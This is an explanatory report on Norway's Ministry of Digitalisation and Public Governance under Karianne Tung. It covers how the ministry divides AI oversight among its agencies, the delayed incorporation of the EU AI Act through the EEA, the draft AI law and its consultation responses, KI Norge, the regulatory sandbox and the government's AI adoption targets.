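# Karianne Tung and Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance on AI

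## The ministry, its minister and the limits of the office

Karianne Oldernes Tung is a Norwegian Labour politician who served as minister of digitalisation and public governance from 16 October 2023 to 11 September 2026. She was the first head of the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet), which opened on 1 January 2024 and makes government policy on information technology, artificial intelligence and the running of the state. Torgeir Micaelsen, who had earlier been a state secretary (a minister's political deputy) under her, succeeded her.

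Tung represented Sør-Trøndelag in the Storting, Norway's parliament, from 2013 to 2017, according to the Norwegian Government's official biography, *Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance Karianne Oldernes Tung*. She sat on the health committee until June 2015 and then on the committee for transport and communications. Just before her appointment as minister, she was chief executive of Trondheim Tech Port, an interest organisation for technology in Trondheim.

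### Why the government created the ministry

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced the ministry on the day he appointed Tung. In the Office of the Prime Minister's *Norway to establish new ministry* (2023), he argued that some policy areas would need more attention in the years ahead. He said that technology affects everyone daily and that the changes offer "enormous opportunities but also require knowledge, management and regulation". He hoped technology would help with the green transition and with the strain that an ageing population puts on public services. He also wanted a more efficient state. Tung therefore had to promote digital technology, regulate it and improve how government works.

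There was a party-political reason too. NewsinEnglish.no's *Støre 'renews' his troubled government* described the reshuffle, which brought in seven new ministers, as an effort to revive one of the most unpopular governments on record before the 2025 election. That may explain the timing, but Støre kept both the ministry and Tung after Labour won in September 2025.

Little of the organisation was new. The government took three departments and about 130 employees out of the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development, and the State Administration Database's *Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance* lists the event as a "founding by secession". For the last weeks of 2023 the old ministry had two ministers, Tung and Erling Sande. In Finansdepartementet's *Prop. 1 S Tillegg 2 (2023–2024)* (2023), an amendment to the 2024 budget, the finance ministry proposed NOK 251.4 million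 for running the new ministry. Of this, NOK 201.4 million came from the old ministry and NOK 40 million covered the direct costs of the split. The remaining NOK 10 million, about 4 per cent, was for strengthening policy work, which was the purpose of the split.

The same budget document gave the ministry responsibility for driving digital work forward (*pådriveransvar*) and a role in coordinating it (*samordningsrolle*). Neither lets the ministry give orders to other ministries.

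The ministry's direct responsibilities are still wide. Its budget bill for 2025 lists IT policy, electronic communications (telephone and broadband networks), data protection, the renewal of the public sector, state employment, government buildings, the county governors, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the budget of the royal household. According to *Håper han blir ryddig og forutsigbar* (Jansen, 2026), the minister is responsible for the pay and conditions of over 165,000 state employees.

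The minister had many responsibilities besides AI, and much of the ministry's money was for work unrelated to computers. When the government split the ministries, it moved NOK 4.4 billion for continuing construction projects and NOK 2.3 billion for running the county governors' offices out of the old ministry's budget. It moved NOK 82 million for Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority.

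### Who does what on AI

The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance makes AI policy and prepares the laws. In November 2026, for example, it announced an AI partnership with the United Kingdom. A day later, it announced a fast-working expert group on what AI means for Norway's basic security interests (*Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026).

Agencies handle advice and supervision. The three that matter most here are the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir), the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) and Datatilsynet, all of which are under the ministry. According to the ministry's *Departments*, the department for digitalisation policy oversees Digdir and Nkom and has administrative responsibility for Datatilsynet. A different department is responsible for Statsbygg, which builds and manages the state's property.

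Digdir is the agency most responsive to the ministry. According to the Norwegian Government's *The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency*, the government formed it on 1 January 2020 from parts of an older public management agency and of Altinn, the state's online reporting portal. Digdir plans digital infrastructure for the whole public sector and houses KI Norge ("AI Norway"), the national body for guidance on AI use. In its annual letter setting the agency's tasks, *2026 tildelingsbrev Digitaliseringsdirektoratet*, the ministry told Digdir to stay flexible enough to take on new assignments at short notice.

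The government has chosen Nkom, the telecommunications regulator, to coordinate supervision under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, once a Norwegian law gives the act effect. The ministry described the role in *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 2 2025* (2025), a letter to Nkom of 27 June 2025. Existing regulators are to supervise AI in their own sectors. Nkom is to help them apply the rules consistently, assist with hard technical or legal questions and lend them experts where necessary. If no regulator clearly covers a case, Nkom assigns it to one or handles it itself. Nkom will also be Norway's contact point for the EU.

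Datatilsynet enforces the GDPR, the European data protection regulation, which applies to the many AI systems that process personal data. The ministry handles Datatilsynet's administration and budget, but unlike Digdir, the authority is independent under data protection law, and the minister cannot instruct it in individual cases.

All three agencies give advice, and their areas can overlap. A company that develops software for sorting job applications, for example, might go to Nkom about its duties under the AI Act, to Datatilsynet about the applicants' personal data and to KI Norge about responsible development in general. In the June 2025 letter, the ministry told the three agencies to work out together where one's guidance should stop and another's begin, with Nkom in the lead and a final proposal due by 14 November 2025. It also told them to set up, under Digdir's leadership, a regulatory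 sandbox, a supervised setting in which organisations develop and test AI systems with help from the authorities. The sandbox is part of KI Norge, but Nkom and Datatilsynet share in running it, and Datatilsynet is to monitor the parts of projects that involve personal data.

The arrangement was evidently still under discussion a year later. In June 2026, the ministry's *Vedlegg 1 til supplerende tildelingsbrev 3 til DFØ 2026* (2026) listed a closer assessment of the structure for enforcing the AI Act among the assignments for DFØ, the state's agency for public and financial management. DFØ had already delivered work on the subject in August 2024.

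Research money comes mainly through the Ministry of Education and Research, which has a separate minister for research and higher education. The ministry oversees the Research Council of Norway, which distributes most of the state's competitive research grants, including those for AI. The amended 2024 budget also gave Tung's ministry NOK 101.7 million to pass to the Research Council for long-term research across its own fields, with no share set aside for AI. Tung could therefore fund some research and argue for more, but the research minister made the main decisions.

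### The health sector as a test of the minister's power

Norwegian ministers answer to the Storting for their own fields and cannot issue orders in another minister's. This seriously restricts the digitalisation minister, whose subject is part of every field, and the restriction is easiest to see in health.

Tung could not have made every hospital in Norway adopt the same AI tool for reading X-rays. The state runs its hospitals through regional health enterprises, which answer to the health minister, so Tung could not have instructed them to buy it. The purchase would also have had to meet the Patient Records Act's strict privacy and security requirements. To share the images with a patient's family doctor, the system would have had to work with those used in primary care, for which the municipalities are responsible.

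The commentator and consultant Haraldsen (2026) argues in *Karianne Tung ble ikke den digitaliseringsministeren Norge trengte* that health digitalisation steers itself, independently of the digital minister. He considers health the sector where digitalisation could do society the most good, but also the one where systems and levels of government have the most trouble working together. He says the sector has special rules because a fault in a hospital's system can harm a patient, while a fault elsewhere in the public sector mostly causes administrative trouble. Haraldsen is otherwise harsh on Tung, which gives some weight to his view that the office is partly to blame.

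"Steers itself" slightly overstates the health sector's independence, because the health minister steers it and hospitals must follow general laws that the digital ministry prepares. These laws cover data protection now and will cover AI if the Storting passes the draft AI law. The digital minister cannot choose a hospital's systems, pay for them out of her ministry's budget or make two health bodies connect theirs.

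Outside her own agencies, Tung had to rely on persuasion in cabinet, shared infrastructure and money. The 2024 budget proposal included NOK 422 million for developing and maintaining common digital services and NOK 136 million for co-financing digital projects, though co-financing works only when the body being offered it wants the project.

### The change of minister in 2026

News of Tung's departure came out the evening before it happened. *Flere medier* (2026), a news agency report published by Tu.no, said several newspapers and the broadcaster NRK had learned that she had asked to be replaced. This was unconfirmed at the time. On 11 September Støre presented his new ministers outside the Royal Palace. *Støre viste frem sine nye statsråder* (Roaldseth and Grimnes, 2026) reported that he told the press Tung had stayed longer than the two of them had agreed at the start. His remark suggests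 a planned exit and gives no sign of a dismissal over policy.

Two other ministers left the same day and a third changed ministries. kode24's *Torgeir Micaelsen er vår nye digitaliseringsminister* (2026) called the changes the largest reshuffle since early 2025, when the Centre Party quit the coalition and Labour began governing alone.

Micaelsen had more experience in national politics than Tung had in 2023. He sat in the Storting for Buskerud from 2005 to 2017 and became chair of its finance committee in 2009. After seven years away from politics, he joined Tung's ministry as state secretary in 2024, then moved to the same rank at the Ministry of Finance in 2025. He therefore already knew the digital ministry and had just spent a year in the one that oversees the budget.

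Digi.no's *Micaelsen tar over Digitaliseringsdepartementet* reports that, at the handover, Tung told the press she was proud to have built the digital foundation that Norway would now build on, and very glad that her former deputy, Micaelsen, was succeeding her. Micaelsen, who inherited an unfinished AI law, stressed in his first remarks that AI also has many negative sides and needs clear limits.

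### The EEA Agreement and the AI Act

Norway is not a member of the EU, but its AI law depends on the EU through the EEA Agreement. The agreement, in force since 1994, brings Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein into the EU's single market. In return, they take over the EU laws that govern that market, without a vote in making them. The EEA Joint Committee, made up of representatives of the EU and the three states, must first agree to add each law to the agreement. Its decision can contain adaptation text, which adjusts the law for countries outside the EU, for instance by giving a task of the European Commission to the three states' own surveillance authority. Norway must then give the law effect at home, and the Storting must pass any new legislation this requires.

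The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is one such market law. It sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and the duties grow with the risk:

- **Prohibited:** uses that the EU considers unacceptable, such as social scoring, or reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.
- **High-risk:** systems that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, for example in recruitment, education or medical devices. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the system have duties of their own.
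- **Transparency duties:** people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, or that a realistic video is a deepfake. A high-risk system can fall under these duties as well.
- **Minimal risk:** everything else, spam filters for instance, with next to no new obligations.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, do not fit a scheme based on use, because the same model can draft a poem or rank job applicants, so the act has separate rules for their providers. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of the content used to train it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models, which the act classifies as having "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Within the EU, the European Commission supervises these providers, while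 national authorities handle most other supervision under the act.

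## Bringing the EU AI Act into Norwegian law

The AI Act applies directly in EU countries, without any national law. It still had no force in Norway in December 2026, because the Joint Committee had not added it to the EEA Agreement and the Storting had not passed an act to bring it into Norwegian law. Tung had aimed for a Norwegian law to take effect in late summer 2026. Her successor inherited a plan to put a bill to the Storting in spring 2027.

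### The route through the EEA Agreement

Norwegian ministries write an "EEA note" on EU laws that may concern Norway. The ministry's note on the AI Act describes the route for bringing the Act into Norwegian law. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* reproduces the note's version of 2 December 2024.

The government first had to decide whether the act belonged in the EEA Agreement. The European Commission had not marked its proposal as relevant to the EEA, but the Council, where the EU governments meet, marked it as relevant in its negotiating position of 6 December 2022. A Norwegian working group came to the same view in autumn 2023. The next step, negotiating adaptation text with the EU, was under way when the ministry published its draft AI law in June 2025 and was still unfinished in August 2026.

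Once the two sides agree, the Joint Committee can add the act to the agreement. Because the AI Act requires new legislation and affects budgets and the organisation of the state, Norway will make its consent conditional on the Storting's approval, as Article 103 of the agreement allows. The Storting must also pass the Norwegian act.

Norway will have little room to change the content of the AI Act. The Act is a regulation, and Article 7(a) of the EEA Agreement requires a state to make an EU regulation part of its own law "as such", meaning as it stands. Article 7(b) covers directives, for which each state chooses the form and method. The ministry's note cites Article 7(b), evidently by mistake, since the ministry then concludes that Norway cannot alter the text beyond what the Joint Committee agrees, which follows from Article 7(a).

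### Police, borders and the Commission's powers

Two parts of the AI Act fit badly into the EEA Agreement. One is its rules for the police and the justice system. The agreement does not cover police and justice cooperation, border and passport control, or foreign and security policy, but the AI Act applies to several of these fields. For example, it bans most live facial recognition by police in public places and treats many systems for policing, asylum and border control as high-risk.

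The ministry started from the view that provisions on law enforcement and criminal procedure fall outside the agreement. It planned to work with the Ministry of Justice and Public Security to examine whether some of them might instead bind Norway through the Schengen cooperation on borders and policing. If they do not, and Norway adds no rules of its own, private employers could have stricter AI duties than the police.

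The other difficulty is that the Commission, through its AI Office, has the sole right to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose AI models. If Norway adopted those provisions unchanged, an EU body would exercise public authority over companies in Norway, which has no vote in the EU. The ministry therefore wanted adaptation text for these provisions, and for those on EU-level supervision when one company makes both a model and the system built on it.

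The ministry did not mention the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which supervises the three EFTA states in the EEA, in its note. It is therefore unclear whether the authority would supervise model providers itself, give formal effect to the Commission's decisions or have no role.

### The draft AI law

The ministry sent the draft out for comment on 30 June 2025 and asked for responses by 30 September. The Norwegian Medical Association (Legeforeningen) relayed the main points to its members in *Høring* (2025). The draft's main provision makes the AI Act Norwegian law by referring to it. Other provisions settle what the EU leaves to each country, especially who supervises and how they can punish breaches.

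Nkom would do more than coordinate. In its response to the consultation, Nkom (2025) describes the division of work that the ministry had in mind for high-risk systems:

| Where the AI is used | Proposed supervisor |
|---|---|
| Products with safety rules of their own, such as toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices | The authority that already supervises the product |
| Financial institutions | Finanstilsynet, the financial supervisor |
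| Policing, migration, border control, courts and democratic processes | Datatilsynet, if these rules become part of the EEA Agreement |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment and essential services | Nkom |

A telecommunications regulator would thus supervise software that ranks job applicants or grades pupils. Nkom acknowledged that it had not traditionally supervised schools, working life or social services. It also doubted that Norway could build up AI expertise in many agencies at once, since they would compete for the same few specialists. It feared having to coordinate sector supervisors who lacked the staff or knowledge for the job, and suggested gathering more of the expertise in Nkom, at least at first. Nkom has an interest in that solution, but the problem is real for a country of Norway's size.

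Independent bodies will have to check some high-risk systems before they are sold. Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, would assess whether these bodies are competent, and the authorities for each sector would then designate them. Nkom wanted one designating authority instead. It pointed to the EU directive on electromagnetic compatibility, which covers far fewer sectors than the AI Act and has two designating authorities in Norway. A body that wants to test products under that directive has to write two applications and then two reports every year.

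For the worst breaches, the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ministry proposed that supervisors should also be able to impose coercive fines, which grow until the offender complies, and to fine public bodies. It proposed no criminal penalties. It asked respondents whether the right to impose a fine should expire after some years, and whether the law should apply on the continental shelf, where Norway's offshore oil and gas industry operates.

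Nkom supported fines for public bodies, because a public authority that breaks the rules can seriously harm people's rights. It said it would concentrate on guidance at first. It was undecided on prison sentences, because the threat would make managers personally answerable but might also scare companies away from useful experiments. Tekna (2025), a union for people with master's degrees in science and technology, went further, asking the ministry to consider criminal penalties for gross breaches. It also wanted the law to cover both the continental shelf and Svalbard.

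Along with the draft, the ministry proposed that Norway ratify the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Norway is a member of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The convention binds states, which must ensure that their laws and practice comply with it, while the AI Act places duties directly on those who make and use AI systems.

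### What the respondents objected to

The ministry received just under 150 responses. Support for the law was common even among its critics. Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) favoured both the law and the convention in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025). The press organisations Norsk Presseforbund, Norsk Redaktørforening, Norsk Journalistlag and Mediebedriftenes Landsforening backed a harmonised set of rules in *Høring* (2025). Datatilsynet submitted its statement on 29 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Norwegian Data Protection Authority submitted consultation statement on proposed Act*.

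The Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud (Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet) criticised the AI Act for relying on companies to judge their own products. In *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (2025), it called Article 6(3) the law's greatest weakness. The act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, that normally make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider avoid the strict duties for a listed system by concluding that the system poses no significant risk.

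Systems that stay in the high-risk class can still discriminate. The ombud used an example from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, about a system that detects skin cancer better on light skin than on dark. Its provider could state that the system is meant to find cancer in light-skinned patients, or specify high accuracy for one group and low accuracy for the other. Either way, the system would work as documented, and darker-skinned patients would get worse care.

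The skin cancer example is convincing, but the ombud slightly overstated the problem when it wrote that providers can decide for themselves whether they want the high-risk duties to cover them. As the ministry explained in the Europalov note, a system on the list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it automatically assesses their personal characteristics. Most software that scores job applicants would do this. Norway could not delete Article 6(3), because it must adopt the regulation unchanged. So the ombud asked for things the government can decide alone, including enough money for supervisors and a requirement that suppliers to the public sector build in protection against discrimination.

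The AI Act does let countries set stricter rules on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council, wanted a general ban, especially on commercial use. The equality ombud agreed, arguing that the technology often works worse on minorities. In Universitetet i Oslo's *Høringssvar* (2025), law researchers at the university also discussed Norway's room to set its own rules and how the AI Act relates to the Council of Europe's convention.

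The union Tekna wanted to forbid AI-based monitoring and emotion recognition at work. The AI Act will give it part of this. In October 2026, Funderud reported that the Act's ban on employers using AI to read staff's emotions will come to Norway, with exceptions (*Nye KI-regler*, 2026).

The dispute over Nkom's independence is more awkward for the ministry, because Nkom is one of its own agencies and might have to investigate a state body under the new law. In a separate draft law on digital services, the ministry had proposed to bar ministries from instructing the supervisors, to guarantee their independence in law. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet asked for the same guarantee in the AI law. The ministry had argued in its consultation paper that the AI Act's own requirement of independence was sufficient, and Nkom agreed. But the ministry justified the guarantee for digital services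 by an EU requirement of independence too, so it is hard to see why only one of the laws needs it.

Responses from business were milder. In its *Høringssvar* (2025), the technology industry association TEK Norge supported the aim of combining responsible use with innovation and competitiveness. The trade ministry, Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet, had no comments on the draft's text, but its *Utkast til ny lov om kunstig intelligens (KI-loven)* (2025) asked for a thorough study of the effects on companies. Such a study would have to consider whether the law could drive AI companies out of Norway. Moving to Sweden or Denmark would gain them nothing, because the AI Act already applies there, and a company that moved further away would still have to follow it for customers in the EU. The cost of compliance could still discourage a small firm from starting.

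A Norwegian government normally answers the consultation responses in the bill itself, so most respondents will have to wait for the ministry's reply.

### A timetable that slipped

In a document that Stortinget published in its 2023–24 session, the government told parliament that it was working to have Norway ready to apply the AI Act at the same time as the EU countries. The ministry explained in the EEA note of December 2024 that Norwegian companies could suffer in the European digital market if Norway's rules differed from the EU's for long.

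On 26 March 2025, Tung said she wanted the Norwegian act in force from late summer 2026, according to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025). She added that "we are on the same starting line as the rest of the EU". This overstated Norway's position, since the act's bans had already applied in the EU for seven weeks. In *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), the ministry told the data protection authority that it planned to put a bill to the Storting in spring 2026. It published the draft on time but did not introduce the bill.

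Part of the explanation is that the EU was rewriting the act. The Commission proposed the amending regulation on 19 November 2025, seven weeks after the Norwegian consultation closed. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July. A Norwegian bill in spring 2026 would have incorporated a text that was about to change. The ministry also lacked a Joint Committee decision, which does not follow automatically when the EU finishes a text.

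The amending regulation matters most for high-risk systems. *Digital omnibus on AI*, from the law firm CMS, gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules. The duties to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes kept their original date of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* from another law firm, Cobalt.

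That day, *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026), a report for the news agency NTB, described the Norwegian plan as behind schedule. Tung told the agency that the government would consult in the autumn on the EU's changes and had an "ambition" to present a bill in spring 2027. She said progress depended partly on the negotiations with the EU.

The government opened the new consultation on 30 October, after Micaelsen had taken over. He said the changes would give businesses simpler requirements and more opportunities to test products, according to Teige (2026) in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*. Citing the ministry's consultation paper, Teige also attributes the EU's postponement partly to technical standards, guidance and national supervision taking longer than expected.

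The Norwegian delay has had little effect on high-risk systems so far, because the strict duties do not yet apply in the EU either. A bill in spring 2027 could still become law before 2 December that year if the Joint Committee acts in time. But Norway is already behind the EU on the bans, the duties of model providers and transparency.

### A recruitment tool and a chatbot

How this affects a company depends on where it sells. Suppose a small firm in Oslo makes a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and a chatbot that answers customers' questions on shopping websites. Until October 2026 it sells both only in Norway.

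In December 2026, the firm has no duties under the AI Act in its home market. The act does not require its chatbot there to tell shoppers that they are talking to a machine. The recruitment tool is subject to Norwegian discrimination law and to the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. The duties under both laws fall largely on the employers who use the tool.

Now suppose the firm launches both products in Sweden in October. Estep notes that Norwegian companies must follow the EU rules for AI systems meant for use in the EU. The firm must therefore make clear to Swedish shoppers that the chatbot is an AI system, unless this is obvious, and mark the chatbot's text in a way that machines can detect. Few special duties apply to the recruitment tool yet, but the bans do. For instance, the firm could not sell a Swedish employer a function that infers employees' emotions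 from video to judge their motivation.

The heavy duties for the recruitment tool, from risk management to human oversight, apply from 2 December 2027. The firm must also complete a conformity assessment, put the CE mark on the product and monitor how it performs after sale. It would have these duties even if it built the tool on someone else's language model because, as Nkom explains, a provider that adapts a general model to a high-risk use takes on the high-risk duties. The Swedish employer must tell applicants that it uses such a system. No new duties for the chatbot start on that date.

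The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. Our Oslo firm could rely on this exemption for a while, but a company that keeps improving its product will probably lose it.

Whether the Norwegian law is in force on 2 December 2027 depends on the Storting and the Joint Committee. If it is, the same duties should apply to a Norwegian firm's sales in Norway and Sweden. If it is not, they will apply only to the firm's business in the EU, where it will also be treated as a company from outside the single market's AI rules. It would then have to appoint a representative in the EU before selling a new high-risk system there, which a Swedish competitor would not have to do.

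### Tung's argument from existing law

Tung denied that the delay left AI unregulated. She told NTB that Norway was well equipped because many of its laws are technology-neutral, meaning they apply whatever tool a person uses. She named privacy, criminal and copyright law, which cover both the development and use of AI, and said the AI law would strengthen the protection. Estep similarly says the main consequence of the delay is that the AI-specific rules are postponed.

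She was right that these laws apply. A fraudster who clones a voice commits fraud, and an employer who feeds job applications into an AI system must have a legal basis for using the personal data. Existing law is weaker where nobody knows that anything has gone wrong. A rejected applicant can complain of discrimination, but can seldom find out that the software marked down people with foreign names. The AI Act requires the provider to look for such faults and document the system before selling it.

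To find out whether an AI system treats ethnic groups differently, a developer often needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet wrote in 2025 that this protection had made such tests difficult in practice. It saw a partial remedy in Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. But the ombud thought this permission too narrow because it applied only to providers, only to training data and only before the system came into use. Developers in Norway cannot rely on Article 10(5) until the AI Act becomes Norwegian law.

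## KI Norge, the targets for AI use and public money

The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance announced KI Norge on 26 March 2025 as a new, larger group of experts within Digdir. KI Norge gives guidance, encourages public bodies and companies to use AI, and brings together people who work on AI in the public sector, business and research. The government could set up KI Norge while the draft AI law was still unfinished because giving advice requires no new legal powers.

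In *We will increase our efforts in prioritised areas*, a chapter of its September 2024 digitalisation strategy, the Norwegian government admitted that neither Digdir nor Datatilsynet could meet the demand for guidance on using personal data.

### KI Norge's launch, budget and first work

On 27 June 2025 the ministry ordered Digdir, in *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2025), to have KI Norge running from August 2026. Tung launched it early, on a Friday in June 2026, apparently the 12th. Its director, Hans Christian Holte, a former head of Nav, the state's labour and welfare administration, was with her. The launch seems to have come before KI Norge was fully at work, since on 16 June Kragh (2026), in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*, still wrote of the tasks awaiting it.

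Tung said in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge* that KI Norge was meant for organisations that wanted to use AI but did not know whether they were allowed to, did not know where to start or could not afford consultants.

KI Norge's first budget was small. In *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026), the ministry put KI Norge at the top of its list of priorities for Digdir, but gave it NOK 10 million of the agency's NOK 1.32 billion to cover both staff and development. If a full-time post costs about NOK 1 million a year, that pays for fewer than ten people, but the ministry had also asked Digdir to propose moving some of its existing resources to KI Norge.

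KI Norge has not had time to do much. In October, Sommerfeldt (2026) wrote in *KI i offentlig sektor 2026* that it was still finding its form. Sommerfeldt works for the IT consultancy Bouvet and helps run a conference on AI in the public sector, where Holte had spoken. In November, KI Norge announced that it would use the course platform of Digital Norway, a non-profit that helps companies digitalise and is partly funded by the ministry. Their first joint product is a short guide to buying AI systems. Digdir is also working with Nkom and Datatilsynet on a single website for the state's AI guidance. As of February, the ministry had not set a deadline for it.

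The government wants to give KI Norge NOK 45.1 million in 2027, including NOK 30 million for work on AI safety (Ruud, 2026, *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*). The remaining NOK 15.1 million is close to what the ministry gave KI Norge and its sandbox in 2026, so nearly all the increase seems to be for safety. The staff would evaluate AI models, partly with methods and tools from experts abroad, and advise on the models' risks and suitable uses.

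Ruud, who runs the company PowerAI, doubts that anyone can simply decide which model is good. He imagines a municipality choosing a model to answer residents' questions. One model writes clear answers but sometimes overlooks an exception in the municipality's rules, while another is more cautious and passes more questions to a caseworker. The manager who runs the telephone queue may prefer the first, while the employee who has to correct the mistakes may prefer the second. Ruud therefore wants KI Norge to show how it reaches its advice, so that a few people's judgement does not become a national recommendation.

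He also suggests a more useful task. If twenty municipalities are considering similar systems, one thorough test of a weakness could save the other nineteen from repeating the work or buying a bad product. It would also be fairly easy to check whether the advice worked, by asking whether the municipalities received it in time and changed what they demanded from the supplier.

### The sandbox

Anyone who uses AI can get general guidance from KI Norge, but the regulatory sandbox is for developers. Digdir's Schultz writes in *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen* that it is meant for providers whose systems are not yet on the market. The ministry wants start-ups and small and medium-sized companies to benefit most. The authorities help participants identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and meet the requirements of the AI Act and other laws.

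A start-up developing software that predicts which elderly people are likely to fall at home might want to train it on health records that municipalities collected to treat patients. Data protection law makes such reuse difficult. The AI Act makes an exception, under strict conditions, for sandbox projects that serve certain public interests, among which Schultz lists public health. The start-up can also later use its sandbox results when it has to show that the finished product meets the act's requirements.

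Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the authorities cannot fine a participant for breaking the act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. But the start-up is still liable for compensation if a faulty prediction injures a patient during the project.

These legal advantages come from the AI Act, so they do not exist in Norway yet, and participants can get only advice. In June 2025 the ministry told the three agencies to take account of the EU's coming rules on sandboxes, but the Commission did not adopt them until 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026).

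It is unclear whether the sandbox has accepted any projects. Sommerfeldt wrote in October that it would be especially interesting to see whether anyone used it, which suggests it had little or no activity by then. The ministry had set aside an extra NOK 4.8 million for it in 2026. Digdir must state in its annual report the number of projects and what it has learnt from them.

Datatilsynet already had a sandbox, which the government set up as part of its national AI strategy. According to OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox on AI* (2025), it is meant to help companies understand what data protection law requires of them. That would help the start-up with its health records, but not with the AI Act's requirements for documentation or human oversight, which the new sandbox is meant to cover.

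### Was the 80 per cent target met?

KI Norge is supposed to help the government reach the targets in its 2024 strategy. The government wanted 80 per cent of "government agencies" to have adopted AI in 2025, and all of them by 2030. The government's list of AI measures has no similar target for companies, about a quarter of which used AI in 2023. The government also promised national AI infrastructure, meaning computing power and language models suited to Norwegian and Sámi languages and to Norwegian society.

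It matters whether municipalities count as government agencies. In the Norwegian Government's speech *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, the target applies to "public organisations", which would normally include them. Municipalities run most schools, nursing homes and family doctor services, so a figure without them leaves out much of the public sector.

The latest available figure comes from Arbeidsgiverbarometeret, a survey that covers only central government employers, such as ministries, directorates, universities and colleges. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år* reports that about 70 per cent of these bodies said they used AI in their daily work, up from 34 per cent in autumn 2023. According to the headline, use doubled in a year and a half, which dates the newer answers to about spring 2025.

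The government was ten percentage points short of its target with more than half a year left. The share had been growing by about two points a month, so state bodies may well have passed 80 per cent before the end of 2025. But that projection does not cover the municipalities, so the government cannot use this survey to show that it met the target for the whole public sector.

### Haraldsen's objection

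Haraldsen thinks the target was wrong in any case. He argues that nobody can measure it meaningfully, because it counts activity and not results, and that it makes AI a goal in itself instead of a way to solve particular problems. He accepts that the public sector uses more AI than before, but says it is impossible to point to concrete gains.

The survey supports his first point. The uses that the ministry mentioned range from writing job advertisements and translating to handling cases and developing services, so an agency that only translates a few letters with AI can count as much as one that has halved its processing times. Another problem is that, under the target of 100 per cent by 2030, an agency that tests AI and sensibly decides against it would count as a failure. Ruud similarly asks Micaelsen whether it would be a success if ten municipalities followed KI Norge's advice not to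 buy a system.

Counting users still has some value. An agency that has never tried AI cannot have gained anything from it, and in 2023 most state bodies had probably never tried it. Tung could see from the figure that this was changing quickly. The figure becomes less useful as the share approaches 100 per cent, because nearly every agency then counts as a user, whether it benefits from AI or merely has a licence.

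Commenting on the 70 per cent figure, Tung told the press that new technology can free up time, improve services and let the state use its people where it needs them most. She gave no measurements of these possible gains and did not answer the objection.

The ministry asks for results in Digdir's co-financing scheme for digital projects, where applicants must estimate their savings year by year and state agencies must accept matching budget cuts later. It has no such requirement for the AI target. For KI Norge, it asks Digdir to report how its activities contribute to innovative and responsible use of AI, which Digdir could do without giving any figures on time or money saved.

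Some better measurements may be coming. Digdir has built Kunnskapsassistenten, an AI assistant for office work in the state. In *Statsbudsjettet 2026* (2026), a letter of 19 June, the ministry gave Digdir NOK 2 million to develop it further with DFØ and asked for a report on its costs, gains and risks by 1 December. The government also plans separate AI statistics for Norway. Neither the report nor the statistics would show what the rise from 34 to 70 per cent achieved.

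Besides criticising the choice of target, Haraldsen notes that Digdir and DFØ, the ministry's own agencies, see the main obstacles to digitalisation as management, funding, cooperation and the ability to realise gains across organisations. The government said in its speech to the Japanese and Norwegian companies that the biggest barrier was competence. KI Norge's courses and guides can help with competence, but KI Norge cannot change how the state funds projects that cost one agency money and save money for another.

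### Research, language models and computing

The largest sum of AI money in these years went to research. In 2023 the government announced a research programme of NOK 1 billion, or NOK 200 million a year for five years. According to the 2024 strategy, this is new money, on top of about NOK 850 million that already went to research on AI and robotics through the Research Council. The Ministry of Education and Research is responsible for the programme.

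The programme supports six AI research centres, one of which deals only with trust. Another, the Norwegian Centre on AI for Decisions, opened on 27 January 2026 with Tung present. In her opening speech, the research minister said that the centre builds on research at the institute Sintef and the university NTNU, and that its partners include the energy company Equinor (Aasland (2026), in *Tale på åpning av KI-senteret AID, Norwegian Centre on AI for decisions*). Any contributions from the companies are in addition to the public billion.

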